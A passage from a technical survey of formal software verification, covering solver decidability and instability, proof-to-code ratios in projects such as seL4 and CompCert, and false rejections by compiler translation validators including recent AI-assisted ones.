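Neither contains "there exists". The final arrows run from round and value to quorum and node, and from quorum to node, so they form no cycle.

Padon and colleagues checked Paxos and five variants with Ivy, a verification tool that uses the solver Z3. The main check averaged between 1.0 and 4.7 seconds, and no run timed out. Z3 never finished on the original versions, before they were rewritten. The same derived relations and similar rewrites worked for all the variants. However, the proposal rule in Stoppable Paxos was so hard to rewrite that they replaced it with a more permissive rule and proved that safe.

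The re-encoding takes skill because the user has to supply the model, derived relations, rewrites, an auxiliary invariant and the final invariant. But every failed attempt yields a finite counterexample, which is much better feedback for a generator than a timeout. These proofs cover the protocols' designs, not running code. Padon and colleagues also acknowledge that some cycles may be unavoidable.

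### Liquid types

A refinement type adds a condition to an ordinary type. For instance, {v : int | 0 ≤ v < len a} is the type of valid positions in array a. Liquid types, which Patrick Rondon, Ming Kawaguchi and Ranjit Jhala introduced in 2008, restrict the conditions to a decidable logic without quantifiers. The logic is typically linear arithmetic plus functions such as len, about which the solver assumes only that equal inputs give equal outputs.

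A function that returns the larger of x and y can have the result type {v : int | v ≥ x and v ≥ y}. For the branch that returns x, the checker must prove that if x > y and v = x, then v ≥ x and v ≥ y. Deciding whether such an implication has a counterexample is NP-complete.

The checker can also work out many conditions that the programmer leaves out. It starts with a finite list of candidates and repeatedly deletes those it can't prove until it can prove all that remain, so it always stops. If a necessary condition isn't on the list, the checker rejects a correct program even though the logic could express that condition.

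A typical property inside the decidable fragment is that every array access is in range. The property that reversing a list twice gives back the original list is outside it, because the solver has no definition of "reverse" and the proof needs induction. In later systems such as Liquid Haskell, the programmer can write the proof as a recursive function whose type states the property. The checker unfolds the definition of "reverse" where the proof calls it, and the recursion provides the induction.

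### Hyperkernel

Restricting the shape of programs can also keep formulas decidable. The SPARK language and the MISRA C coding rules restrict safety-critical code partly to make it easier to analyse. *Hyperkernel* (Nelson, Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues, 2017) applies such a restriction to an operating-system kernel. It redesigns the interface of xv6, a small Unix-like teaching system, so that none of the 50 handlers for system calls and other events contains an unbounded loop or recursion.

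The system call `dup` shows the change. A process refers to its open files by small numbers, and `dup` creates a second number for the same file. The POSIX standard requires the lowest unused number, so the kernel must check that every lower one is taken, and the work grows with the size of the file descriptor table. In Hyperkernel, the caller chooses the number and the kernel only checks that it is free, which takes a small, constant number of steps.

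With finite handlers, the verifier can follow every path through the code and needs no loop invariants. It translates the paths into mostly quantifier-free formulas over bit vectors and uninterpreted functions, and passes them to Z3. The check takes about 15 minutes on eight cores, and raising the maximum number of memory pages a hundredfold did not noticeably change that time.

Verifying Hyperkernel, a kernel of 7,419 lines, required people to write only 1,067 lines of specification and 197 lines of invariant. An experienced developer could verify a new system call within an hour. But several researchers had spent about a year on the project and gone through three major designs. Much of the effort had therefore moved from writing proofs to finding a design that the solver could handle. The UNSAT research group's project page, *Hyperkernel*, lists three later systems that extend or reuse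 the verifier.

The design gave up standard calls such as `fork`, `exec` and `mmap`, which do too much work to be finite, so programs have to assemble them from smaller calls in unverified libraries. Three of the eight relevant bugs that xv6's developers had recently fixed could still occur in those libraries, although they could no longer harm the kernel. The verifier doesn't prove that the list of free pages is complete or that every process eventually gets to run. The kernel uses only one processor and has no threads, shared pages or Unix permissions, limits that it partly inherited from xv6. Its start-up code is unverified and larger than it would otherwise be.

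The kernel also relies on hardware virtualisation to keep its memory separate from that of user programs, which simplifies the proofs. As a result, a minimal system call takes 490 processor cycles, compared with 125 on Linux. Handling a memory fault in a user program is faster than on Linux, taking 615 cycles instead of 2,917, because the processor can deliver the fault directly to the program.

### Slow and unstable solvers

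A decidable question can still take far too long to answer. For example, a bit-vector formula can express the condition that two 1,024-bit numbers greater than 1 have a given 2,048-bit product. Finding numbers that satisfy it means factoring that product, and RSA encryption is secure only while this is impractical.

The wording of a property also affects how well a solver can handle it. Hyperkernel's specification says that no two processes share a root page table. The direct version, that two processes with the same page must be the same process, is decidable but did not work well in practice. Nelson and colleagues replaced it with an inverse function that maps each page back to its owner, which the solver could handle.

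Limiting the number of rounds and values makes the original Paxos model decidable. Padon and colleagues found that checking it with two values and four rounds took 2.5 seconds on average. With eight rounds, two of ten runs reached the 300-second limit, and with sixteen rounds, nine did. The runs differed only in the random seed for Z3's heuristics, so with eight rounds the seed alone could determine whether the check succeeded in time.

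Verifiers that work outside the decidable fragments have a well-known problem called solver instability. The solver uses heuristics to choose which instances of each "for all" statement to try. Renaming a variable or reordering the assumptions can change these choices, and a proof that took seconds may then time out. A gate that requires the proof would then reject code it accepted the day before, even though neither the code's meaning nor its specification had changed.

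In 2023, Yi Zhou and colleagues built Mariposa, a tool that measures the problem by generating many equivalent versions of a query and counting how many the solver can prove. A query is stable if nearly all versions succeed, unsolvable if nearly none do, and unstable otherwise.

Unstable queries are usually a small minority. *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* (2025) applied Mariposa to projects in Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. All 363 queries from the IronKV project were stable, and 5 of the 1,472 from Splinter were unstable. The paper describes Verus programs as more stable than those of comparable tools, so these rates of instability are probably lower than most. Even a few unstable queries can be a nuisance, because the gate rejects a program if a single query fails.

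Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026), in *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, found that difficult queries were more often unstable. They ran 60,000 reordered queries through the solvers Z3 and cvc5 with a 20-minute limit. They counted a query as unstable if its running times varied by at least as much as their average, or if a substantial share of its versions timed out while others succeeded. In random samples, between 0% and 9% of queries were unstable, depending on their source and the solver. Among hard queries from bounded model checking, which looks for errors in runs of limited length, 29% were unstable with Z3.

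Solvers can be unstable even on decidable fragments. Some of the queries came from KLEE, a tool that explores a program's paths and produces decidable, quantifier-free formulas over bit vectors and arrays. cvc5 was unstable on 9% of the random sample and Z3 on none of it, so the choice of solver can matter as much as the logic.

Several partial remedies exist. Evans and colleagues describe Shake, which removes irrelevant assumptions from a query, and Cazamariposas, which looks for the quantified statements that cause an instability and suggests repairs. *Towards SMT Solver Stability via Input Normalization* (2024) rewrites queries into a standard form, so that renaming or reordering has less effect. Normalization can't help when an edit changes a query's meaning. Evans and colleagues also suggest ordering a query for speed. Some queries that originally took nearly 16 minutes needed almost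 no time in their best order.

Certificates avoid the problem for code that has already passed, because replaying a stored proof requires no search. If the code changes, someone may have to find a new proof, and a gate that reruns the solver each time is exposed to instability at every edit and solver upgrade. When Nelson and colleagues repeated Hyperkernel's verification with one version of Z3 from each month between January 2016 and July 2017, however, the running time was mostly stable, with occasional spikes.

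## Proof and annotation ratios in completed verification projects

A project's proof ratio is its lines of proof and annotation divided by its lines of executable code. Hyperkernel's ratio is about 0.03. Other well-known systems verified before AI models could write proofs have ratios from about 2 to 19.

Most of the sizes in the table come from *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), a blog post by Gernot Heiser, who worked on seL4, a small operating-system kernel. Heiser took a list of ratios from a peer-reviewed paper and published the line counts used to calculate them, but didn't name the paper or two of the systems in it. The size of seL4's code comes from *Proof Statistics*, a page by its developers, Trustworthy Systems. The CompCert figures come from Leroy's *Verifying a compiler* (2011). Coq is the former name of Rocq.

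| System | Property proved | Tool | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Ratio | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, a kernel | The C code does what its specification says | Isabelle | 8,700 | 165,000 | 19 | 11, or 20.5 with tools |
| CertiKOS, a kernel | The same, with several processors running at once | Coq | 6,500 | 95,000 | 15 | – |
| SeKVM, a hypervisor | Virtual machines cannot read or alter each other's data | Coq | 3,800 | 24,000 | 6 | – |
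| CompCert, a C compiler | The compiled program behaves as the source program does | Coq | 50,000 with proof | – | – | 4 |
| Ironclad, a set of secure applications | The applications and the system code under them meet their specifications | Dafny | 7,000 | 33,000 | 5 | – |
| Smaller unnamed system | – | Verus | 500 | 5,000 | 10 | – |
| Larger unnamed system | – | Verus | 4,600 | 11,000 | 2 | – |

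CompCert has no proof-to-code ratio because the total covers both the compiler and its proof. Leroy explains in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* that the developers used Coq both to program the compiler and to prove it correct.

The two projects with effort figures went at a similar pace. seL4's developers wrote about 15,000 lines of proof per person-year, leaving aside their work on tools, and CompCert's wrote about 12,500 lines of program and proof. By 2018 CompCert had reached about 100,000 lines and six person-years, according to the Hasp Project's *Formal Verification of Compilers*, which is nearly 17,000 lines per person-year. (In 2026 an AI model wrote a 7,800-line proof for another compiler in about four days, as *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes.)

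### seL4's person-years

Klein and colleagues' *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (2014) breaks down the cost of seL4. The kernel itself took 2.2 person-years: two for a prototype in the language Haskell and two months for the C version. The correctness proof took about 20.5:

- 9 person-years on proof tools, automation and general libraries;
- about half a person-year on two formal specifications, an abstract one and a more detailed one that the team derived from the Haskell prototype;
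- 8 person-years to prove that the detailed specification follows the abstract one;
- 3 person-years to prove that the C code follows the detailed specification.

In the 8-year step, 80% of the effort went into invariants, which are facts about the kernel's data that every operation must preserve. The other 20% went into showing that the two specifications correspond.

The proof specific to seL4 therefore took about five times as much effort as the kernel, and more than nine times as much with the tools included. Not all of this effort counts as checkability tax, because the kernel that took 2.2 person-years was not yet correct. Testing and early use had found 16 defects in the C code, and the proof then found 144 more. Without a proof, someone would have had to find those defects another way.

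Some of the work did not improve correctness. The 8-year step led to about 500 changes to the two specifications, and roughly half of them only made the proof easier. The C code needed another 54 changes for the same reason.

The effort figures for the correctness proof are rough estimates, but for its later security proofs the team recorded every contributor's time week by week. The security proofs took 4.1 person-years in total. The proof of integrity, which says that a program cannot change data without permission, took 7.4 person-months. Because the team had already proved that the C code follows the abstract specification, it could prove integrity for the specification alone, and the result then held for the code. The team estimates that proving integrity directly for the code would have taken ten times as long.

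The proof of confidentiality took 40.7 person-months, of which 18.5 were spent removing unspecified choices from the abstract specification and repairing the proofs that this broke.

The team puts the total cost of the kernel and its correctness proof at $362 per line of code. It expects a similar kernel to cost $127 per line now that the tools and libraries exist. For comparison, it cites an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for certification at the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, an international security standard. Neither the $127 nor the $1,000 is a measured cost, so the comparison is weak evidence that proof is cheaper than certification.

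### Why the ratios are hard to compare

Heiser calls the proof-to-code ratio meaningless, mainly because it ignores how much the proof establishes, and illustrates this with a sorting function. If the specification requires only that the output is in order and has the same length as the input, a function that ignores the input's values and returns 0, 1, 2 and so on would pass. Requiring every output element to occur in the input rules that out, but still allows a function to turn [1, 0, 1] into [0, 0, 1]. A full specification must also say that each number occurs equally often in both lists. Each addition makes the proof longer while the code stays the same, so the ratio gets worse even though the proof establishes more.

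Dividing lines of proof by lines of specification instead of lines of code changes the order of the projects. seL4 has the highest ratio of proof to code, but CertiKOS has 68 lines of proof per line of specification, compared with 34 for seL4. Ironclad has about 9.5, and the two Verus systems have 8.3 and 4.6. Heiser has an interest in this argument because the usual comparison makes seL4's verification look laborious, but the sorting example holds regardless.

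The ratio also depends on which lines are counted. seL4's ratio of 19 comes from dividing 165,000 lines of handwritten proof by all 8,700 lines of C. But the proof covers only 7,500 of those lines, because the team left out the code that starts the kernel. With libraries and some tool-generated proofs included, the proof totals 200,000 lines. Dividing that by 7,500 gives 27, about 40% more than 19, for the same kernel and theorem. Both ways of counting are defensible, and published accounts mix them. Trustworthy Systems describes all 200,000 lines as manually written, while Heiser says the total includes generated proofs.

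The larger Verus system shows an even wider gap. The original paper reported a ratio of 7.5, but the line counts its authors later sent Heiser give a ratio of 2.3.

A line of proof also represents different work in different tools. Dafny and Verus use an SMT solver for most proof steps, so their ratios should be lower than those of Isabelle or Coq. These lower ratios don't include the time users spend working out why the solver failed. Hyperkernel's ratio also excludes the long search for a suitable design.

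*VeruSAGE* (Yang, Neamtu and colleagues, 2025) collects 849 proof tasks from eight systems that people verified with Verus, including a memory allocator, a storage system and an operating system called Atmosphere. On average, a task contains 496 lines of specification and 50 lines of proof. These averages can't be turned into a ratio for a whole system, because each task repeats every definition it depends on and omits the proofs of the lemmas it uses.

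In systems code, only about one of the 50 lines of proof belongs to a loop invariant, compared with 8 out of 10 in an earlier set of small Verus exercises. Loops are rare in these systems, but a single loop can need a long invariant, and one in Atmosphere has 149 lines.

### What makes a proof expensive

Staples, Jeffery and colleagues (2014), in *Productivity for proof engineering*, found that effort rose in proportion to lines of proof across nine projects connected with seL4. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, report that a straight line accounts for 91% of the variation in effort across the nine projects and 93% across 24 contributions by individuals. However, the number of lines per week differed considerably between the two analyses, and all the projects came from one organisation, so the result supports using lines to compare effort within a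 team more than between teams.

Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, examined whether the size of a statement could be used to estimate the cost of its proof before the proof is written. They studied 15,018 lemmas with about 215,000 lines of proof, taken from four parts of the seL4 proof and two other large Isabelle projects. They measured a statement's size by counting the distinct definitions needed to express it, including the definitions those depend on. In all six projects, proof length grew roughly with the square of this count.

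Proof work likely grows faster than system size because every operation must preserve every invariant. With 10 operations and 10 invariants, there are 100 facts to prove. A system twice as large, with 20 of each, has 400.

At first, statement size accounted for 85% of the variation in proof length in one part of the seL4 proof but only 15% in another. Statements that mention large definitions without needing them weakened the fit. For example, the statement that a queue is either empty or not empty has a one-step proof, however complicated the definition of a queue is. When Matichuk and colleagues ignored definitions that the proof never used, statement size accounted for between 73% and 94% of the variation.

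This correction makes the result less useful for prediction, because the definitions a proof uses are not known until the proof exists. Klein and colleagues suggest that an experienced engineer could remove the obviously irrelevant definitions in advance. The 15,018 lemmas are also not independent observations, since the length of each proof includes the lemmas it depends on, so the same lines count many times. The formula does not carry over between projects either, because the coefficient of the squared size ranged from 0.006 to about 4.

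Blanchette and colleagues later studied about 200 entries in a public archive of Isabelle proofs, in work that Klein and colleagues summarise. The square law fitted only about 50 of the entries well. Software verification was the most common subject among the entries that fitted best, so the pattern may be typical of proofs about programs rather than of proofs in general.

Within seL4, the length of each system call's specification was closely proportional to the length of the C code that implements it. If proof length grows with the square of specification length, the ratio of proof to code doubles when the system doubles in size, and seL4's ratio of 19 would not apply to a program of 100,000 lines. One weakness in this reasoning is that specification size was measured in lines for the comparison with C, but in number of definitions for the quadratic relationship.

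Heiser calculates that if proof effort grows with the square of the specification's size, splitting a system into ten independent modules cuts the effort to a tenth. The calculation leaves out the work of proving that the modules fit together, and real modules are seldom independent. Heiser doubts that splitting seL4 would have helped, because almost everything in it is connected to everything else.

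The choice of language can also reduce the proof work. The seL4 group designed Cogent, a language for file systems and similar code, whose compiler generates C and a proof that the C matches the source. Cogent has no loops or recursion, and a program must use certain variables exactly once, which prevents two parts of the program from changing the same data unexpectedly. As a result, people writing proofs no longer have to reason about memory layout or overlapping objects. Klein and colleagues report about 0.69 person-months of proof per 100 lines of Cogent, compared with 1.65 per 100 lines of C in seL4. The Cogent figure covers only two operations of one file system, and the loops that Cogent forbids are in C libraries that need their own proofs.

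### Keeping a proof current

A proof applies to one version of the code, so if code must pass a proof check before it is accepted, the proof must be repaired after every change that affects it. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* gives several examples from seL4, where the effort needed to repair the proof depends much more on what the change affects than on its length.

Small optimisations that took a day to write took two or three days to verify. A new system call that combined several existing ones took a day to design and build, and about a week to verify. Adding interrupts, page tables and separate address spaces altered 12% of the existing prototype and added another 37%. Verifying this work took 1.5 to 2 person-years, about 32% of the verification time the team had already spent.

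The worst case was a change to less than 5% of the code. In seL4, a program needs a token called a capability for each thing it is allowed to do. The team added a single-use capability for replying to a message, which the kernel creates when the message arrives and deletes after the reply. Creating and deleting capabilities safely depends on many conditions, and the kernel now had to meet them in many new places. Some of the conditions turned out to be false there, so the team had to change invariants and prove them again for the whole kernel. This took about a person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort. (That percentage implies an original effort of about six person-years, so it probably refers to the proof as it stood then and not to the final 11.)

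A later redesign of the scheduler, which limits how long an interrupt can wait, took nine person-months of proof work because it introduced a new invariant for the whole kernel. Because changes can require this much proof work, the team tests them in an experimental version and moves them into the main one only after discussing them with the people who maintain the proof. The verified kernel can therefore be slower than the fastest version available. However, the team reports that it no longer has to fix implementation bugs in the verified code, which is a large part of maintenance for most software.

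These examples are not enough to estimate yearly maintenance effort. The seL4 proofs grew from 200,000 lines in 2009 to more than 600,000 by 2017, but much of the growth came from new properties and new hardware. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that their studies of effort concentrated on first-time proofs, although by then the team had been maintaining seL4 for twice as long as it had taken to build and verify.

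Large proofs also need maintenance unrelated to changes in the code. Bourke, Daum and colleagues, in *Challenges and Experiences in Managing Large-Scale Proofs*, draw on seL4 and another large Isabelle project, Verisoft. The problems they identify include the wait between editing a proof and seeing the result, and the reorganisation of old proofs. They built a tool called Levity that moves lemmas to more suitable files.

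A new version of the checker can help or hurt. Yang and colleagues found that Verus had improved so much in two or three years that many functions no longer needed their hand-written annotations. But they excluded one verified system, VeriSMo, from their collection because it still depended on a modified copy of a very old version of Verus.

### The projects that are missing from the table

All the named systems in the table are finished, and people chose them partly because a proof looked possible. Teams that run out of money or patience rarely publish a ratio. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* mentions two unfinished projects from the 1970s. The UCLA Secure Unix team spent five person-years and completed 90% of its specification but only 20% of the proofs about its code. The Provably Secure Operating System never reached substantial proofs about code. Better tools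 might have saved either project, but the table still omits any modern projects that stalled in the same way.

Selection also happens within projects. seL4's developers designed the kernel with the proof in mind and left its start-up code and 600 lines of assembly unverified. A team verifying all of an existing program of the same size that was not designed for proof would probably face a higher ratio than the table suggests.

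For a new application designed for proof from the start, though, seL4's ratio may well be too pessimistic, because kernels are unusually hard to verify. Heiser jokingly defines a microkernel as what is left after the easy parts are removed. Much application code consists of those easier parts and has fewer invariants that span the whole program.

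## False rejections by validators that check each compiler output

Translation validation checks each output of a compiler instead of proving the compiler correct for every program, as CompCert's developers did for most of theirs. After a compilation, or after each step of one, a separate program called a validator compares the code before and after and tries to prove that its behaviour was preserved. Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman introduced the method in 1998. They applied it to a non-optimising compiler that translated SIGNAL, a language for control systems, into C, according to *Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler* (Necula, 2000).

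When a validator checks each compiler output, the compiler is the generator and the source program is the specification, so nobody has to write a separate one. This setting is also good for measuring false rejections, because an established compiler is nearly always right and nearly every rejection of its output is therefore false.

The compiler's output doesn't have to match the source program on every input. C leaves the result of some operations undefined, such as adding 1 to the largest signed integer, and a compiler may assume that programs never perform them. A validator that allows for this proves refinement, which means that wherever the source program's behaviour is defined, the output does only what the source could have done.

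### Validating one optimised loop

Necula's main example is a loop that stores g·i + 3 at each position i of an array. In simplified form, the source and the compiler's output (the target) look like this:

```
source:
    i := 0
    while i < n:
        a[i] := g*i + 3;  i := i + 1

target:
    j := 0;  r := 3
    while j < n:
        a[j] := r;  j := j + 1;  r := r + g
```

The compiler has replaced a multiplication with a cheaper addition, an optimisation called strength reduction. A validator can check it in four steps:

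1. Match points in the two programs that they should reach together. Here these are the two starts, the two loop tests and the two ends.
2. Guess a relation between the variables at each matched pair. At the loop tests it is i = j and r = g·i + 3, with n, g and the contents of the array the same in both programs.
3. Follow both programs from each matched pair to the next, and write down the conditions under which the relation still holds on arrival.
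4. Prove those conditions.

For this loop, step 3 produces four conditions:

- Entry: when i = 0, j = 0 and r = 3, the relation holds, because 3 = g·0 + 3.
- Same path: i < n exactly when j < n, which follows from i = j.
- Same effect: both loops write the same value to the same position, which follows from r = g·i + 3.
- Preservation: after one more pass, r + g = g·(i + 1) + 3, which follows from r = g·i + 3 by multiplying out.

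By induction, the two loops then do the same thing for every n. The relation is the two-program counterpart of a loop invariant.

If g is a global variable that the target reads only once, before the loop, a further condition is that writing to the array never changes g. Necula's validator assumes this because GCC, the compiler it checks, does too. Necula admits that the assumption can be false, since nothing in the program keeps i within the array's bounds.

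This optimisation is correct, but a validator that looks only for pairs of equal variables would reject it. It would find i = j but no match for r, because no source variable equals g·i + 3 at the loop test, so it could not show that the two loops write the same values.

Validators can also fail at the other steps. Necula's validator can fail to match points in the source and target after loop unrolling, which repeats the loop body so that the program tests the loop condition less often. The matching relies on every branch in the target being a copy of a branch in the source.

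*Evaluating Value-Graph Translation Validation for LLVM* (Tristan, Govereau and Morrisett, 2011) gives an example that fails at the proof step. A loop runs while i < strlen(p), where strlen computes the length of the string p. LLVM, a widely used compiler framework, moves the call to strlen in front of the loop so that it happens only once. This is correct if the loop never changes the string, but the paper's validator had no rules about strlen, so it could not prove that a second call would return the same length.

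### Rejection rates for GCC and LLVM

Necula tested the GCC validator by compiling GCC itself, which has 5,909 functions, and the Linux kernel. The validator gets no help from the compiler. It matches points in the two versions of the code by comparing the order of function calls, the serial numbers that GCC gives to instructions, and source line numbers. It then starts from the returns, where both versions must give the same result and leave memory in the same state, and works backwards to find the equations that must hold earlier.

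The share of equations that the validator could not solve depended on the optimisation:

| GCC optimisation | What it does | Unsolved equations |
|---|---|---|
| Common-subexpression elimination | Reuses results already computed | 3.5% |
| Loop optimisation | Unrolls and rearranges loops | 3.2% |
| Register allocation | Assigns variables to processor registers | 0.1% |
| Scheduling | Reorders instructions | 0.01% |

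These rates are shares of equations, not functions. One unsolved equation is enough to reject a function, and checking one optimisation produced about 270 equations per function. If the failures were spread evenly, a rate of 3.5% would mean nine or ten unsolved equations in the average function, and hardly any function would pass. But Necula reports false alarms in about 10% of functions for the worst optimisations and in very few for most others, so the failures must be concentrated in a minority of functions.

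Tristan and colleagues later quoted a false-alarm rate of roughly 5% for Necula's common-subexpression results. That figure appears to be the sum of the 3.5% of equations left unsolved and the 1.5% of cases in which the validator failed to match a branch, so it can't be compared with a percentage of functions.

The validator LLVM-MD turns each function, before and after optimization, into a graph that shows how every value depends on others. It then simplifies both graphs with rules that mimic the rewrites LLVM usually makes, such as replacing 3 + 3 with 6 and x + x with a left shift of x. If the two graphs become identical, it accepts the function.

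Tristan and colleagues ran seven LLVM optimisations in sequence on the database SQLite and 11 C programs from a standard benchmark suite, then validated only the final result. Their validator, LLVM-MD, accepted 80% of the functions. They counted every rejection as a false rejection, and rejected a whole function if even one of its optimisations failed to validate. SQLite had the highest acceptance rate, close to 90%, but they had designed the validator's rules by studying SQLite.

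They also tested optimisations one at a time, and the results depended heavily on the rules:

- Global value numbering, which finds computations that must give the same value, was the hardest to validate. LLVM-MD accepted about 50% of functions with no simplification rules and far more with all of them.
- Loop-invariant code motion, which moves unchanging computations out of loops, started at 75–80% and barely improved with more rules. The remaining failures came largely from LLVM's knowledge of library functions such as strlen.
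- Constant propagation, which replaces variables with known values, did very poorly without rules. Rules for constants and branches brought one program, bzip2, to 100%.

Most of these false rejections can be fixed with little work by adding the missing rule. LLVM-MD took only about three person-months to build. But the rules have to be updated as the compiler changes, and each added rule must also be correct. The guarantee is also limited to programs that terminate without run-time errors.

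The seL4 kernel needed a validator because its proof covered only the C code, and GCC, which compiled that code, was unverified. In 2013 Thomas Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Gerwin Klein used SMT solvers to prove that the binary refines the C code. Here too the validator accepted less code under more aggressive optimisation, handling the kernel at GCC's optimisation level 1 but only most of it at level 2.

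### Alive2 and the difference between refuted and undecided

A validator can reject a compiler's output because it has found an input on which the compiled code is wrong, or because it could not determine whether the code is correct. Necula's validator and LLVM-MD do not distinguish these cases. In *Alive2* (2021), Lopes, Lee and colleagues describe an LLVM validator that does. They aimed for no false alarms, so that LLVM's developers could treat each counterexample as a bug.

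Alive2 checks loops without guessing a relation for them. It copies each loop body a fixed number of times, which leaves code without loops, and uses the solver Z3 to search for an input on which the target fails to refine the source. It is unsound because it ignores any run that needs more iterations. On the strength-reduction example, it would compare the two loops only for small n, so it would also accept a target that goes wrong at n = 1,000.

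Lopes and colleagues tested Alive2 on 36 randomly chosen, publicly reported LLVM bugs, and it caught 29. It missed five because it assumes that a function call never changes the caller's local variables. Of the other two, one involved an infinite loop and one appeared only after about 65,000 loop iterations. Raising Alive2's limit on iterations covers longer runs but makes the formulas larger. When Lopes and colleagues raised the limit on LLVM's own tests, Alive2 accepted fewer of them because more checks ran out of time or memory.

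They also ran Alive2 while compiling five C programs at a high optimisation level, with one minute and one gigabyte of memory for each solver query. LLVM's optimisations changed a function about 24,000 times. Adding up the results for the five programs gives:

- 53% used a feature that Alive2 did not support;
- 24% ran out of time or memory;
- 22% passed;
- 0.3%, or 84 cases, had a counterexample.

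Lopes and colleagues inspected all 84 changes that Alive2 refuted by hand and traced most to one real mistake in LLVM. But requiring Alive2's approval would have meant rejecting 78% of the changes, nearly all without any evidence of an error. Even among the changes it supported, Alive2 ran out of time or memory on about 70 for each one it refuted. Raising the time limit from one minute to five increased the number of accepted changes by less than 5%.

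These results look far worse than LLVM-MD's 80%, but Alive2 had a harder task because it checked many more kinds of optimisation and modelled undefined behaviour, which LLVM-MD ignored.

### Hints, proved validators and fallback code

One remedy for false rejections is for the compiler to give the validator a hint about what it changed. In the example above, the hint would be the equation r = g·i + 3. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2018) built Crellvm, a system of this kind for LLVM. The compiler outputs a proof along with the optimised code, and a validator verified in Coq checks the proof. This is a form of Necula's proof-carrying code in which the compiler is the producer.

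To produce hints, compiler developers have to add code to each optimisation and update it whenever the optimisation changes. Tristan and colleagues decided against hints for LLVM because its developers revise the optimisations so quickly. They cite a GCC validator by Kanade and colleagues that relied on extensive changes to the compiler and had no false alarms on three optimisations, but it could handle functions of only a few hundred instructions, while LLVM-MD routinely handled functions of several thousand.

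Another remedy is to design a validator for a single compiler step, as CompCert does for register allocation and some other steps. Because the step changes code only in limited ways, its validator needs much less guesswork. CompCert's developers proved in Coq that the validator accepts only correct results, so the optimisation itself needs no proof and can use whatever heuristics work best.

Checking each compilation step with its own validator requires a separate validator and proof for every step, whereas a general-purpose validator would be written and proved only once. The proof also doesn't rule out false rejections. If a correct result fails the check, compilation stops and the user gets no program. Validating an optimisation's output can still be less work than proving the optimisation correct. Tristan and colleagues report that earlier research found it surprisingly easy to validate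 software pipelining, an intricate optimisation that overlaps successive passes of a loop.

The third remedy is to limit the effect of false rejections instead of preventing them. LLVM-MD replaces each rejected function with its unoptimised version and keeps the others optimised, so a false rejection may make the program slower but never prevents it from compiling. At an acceptance rate of 80%, one function in five loses its optimisations. The effect on speed depends on which functions are rejected, and Tristan and colleagues did not measure it. A program that spends most of its time in one rejected function would lose most of the benefit of optimisation.

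LLVM-MD also discards valid optimisations when a single one in the same function fails validation. Validating after each step and keeping the last accepted version would save more of them, but would require running the validator several times. Both approaches need an earlier version that is good enough to use. An optimiser always has one, but a tool that translates C into Rust to eliminate memory errors does not, because it can only fall back on the original C code.

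### Equivalence proofs written by AI models

AI models could reduce the number of undecided cases, because they can look for the relation and the proof without a fixed list of rules. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a validator called Trivet that works this way. Ordinary code generates the outline of a Lean proof and fills in the routine cases, and an AI model completes the rest. At the same time, the model proposes counterexamples, and Lean checks both these and the proofs.

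Liao and colleagues tested Trivet on 148 LLVM transformations, half of them correct. It proved all 74 correct ones and refuted 73 of the 74 wrong ones. The undecided transformation replaced a loop, which adds x to a total n times, with the product x·n. This is wrong when n is 0 and x is "poison", LLVM's marker for the result of certain undefined operations, because the loop returns 0 but the product is poison. The model used up its attempts without finding a counterexample that Lean accepted. A gate would still have been right to reject this transformation.

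Thirty of the correct transformations had no loops and used fixed-width integers, so Alive2 could attempt them too. With two hours per transformation, Alive2 proved 20 and Trivet proved all 30. Alive2 failed to prove, for example, that (x / y)·y is never greater than x for unsigned 32-bit integers, which Trivet proved in under six minutes. Liao and colleagues had chosen half of the 30 because Alive2 could not decide them in ten seconds, so Alive2 should usually accept a larger share of such code.

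On the other half, Alive2 took less than a second per case, while Trivet typically took nearly eight minutes, so it makes sense to run Alive2 first and use an AI model only on the cases it leaves undecided. The proofs for loop-free code cost $1.47 on average. When the model had to write the entire proof without an outline, the same proofs cost $13.23, and it completed only 47 of 60.

The only loops Trivet supports are simple ones that the compiler has replaced with loop-free code, but it can find relations that are far from obvious. In one case, the source divides n by a and then counts how many times it can subtract b from the result, while the target divides n by a·b. If x is what remains and q is the count so far, the relation is q + ⌊x/b⌋ = ⌊n/(a·b)⌋, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The proof holds for any number of passes through the loop, which Alive2's method can't establish.

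### AI-written translations from C to Rust

When an AI model writes the code, the output being validated can no longer be assumed to be almost certainly correct. *Heimdall* (2026) reports that most C-to-Rust translators rely on tests or fuzzing. It describes a system for eBPF programs that counts a translation as successful only if a symbolic comparison shows that it is equivalent to the original.

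Kim, Ryu and Hong had an AI model translate 519 C programs, averaging 13 lines, into Rust (*C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof*, 2026). Their validator, R2C2, compiles both versions to LLVM's intermediate representation so that it can compare them in the same language. AI agents then either write a refinement proof for the Rocq proof assistant to check or propose a counterexample, which R2C2 tests by running both programs.

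R2C2 proved 486 translations correct, found counterexamples for 26 and left 7 undecided because they used features it did not support. Kim and colleagues found that only 3 of the 26 counterexamples were genuine. In one, the C program stores a string's length in a 32-bit integer, so it processes only the first three characters of a string of 2³² + 3 characters, while the Rust version runs through the whole string and crashes. The other two translations differ from the original only if the computer runs out of memory, and Kim and colleagues accept that some users would call them correct.

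The 23 false counterexamples involve inputs on which the C program's behaviour is undefined, mostly because a signed integer overflows. Any Rust behaviour is acceptable for those inputs. But the compiler had already turned the overflow into wrapping arithmetic, so R2C2 compared the Rust version with a result that C does not guarantee. A counterexample can therefore show a real difference from the compiled C code even when the translation is correct.

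If we count these 23 and any correct translations among the 7 undecided, R2C2 falsely rejected between 4.5% and 5.8% of correct translations. Kim and colleagues ran two older validators on the same translations. VERT combines random testing with a search of runs up to a fixed length, and RustAssure compares symbolic results. Both left far more undecided:

| Validator | Outputs checked | Accepted | Refuted | Undecided or unsupported |
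|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alive2, on five C programs | about 24,200 | 5,364 | 84 | about 18,800 |
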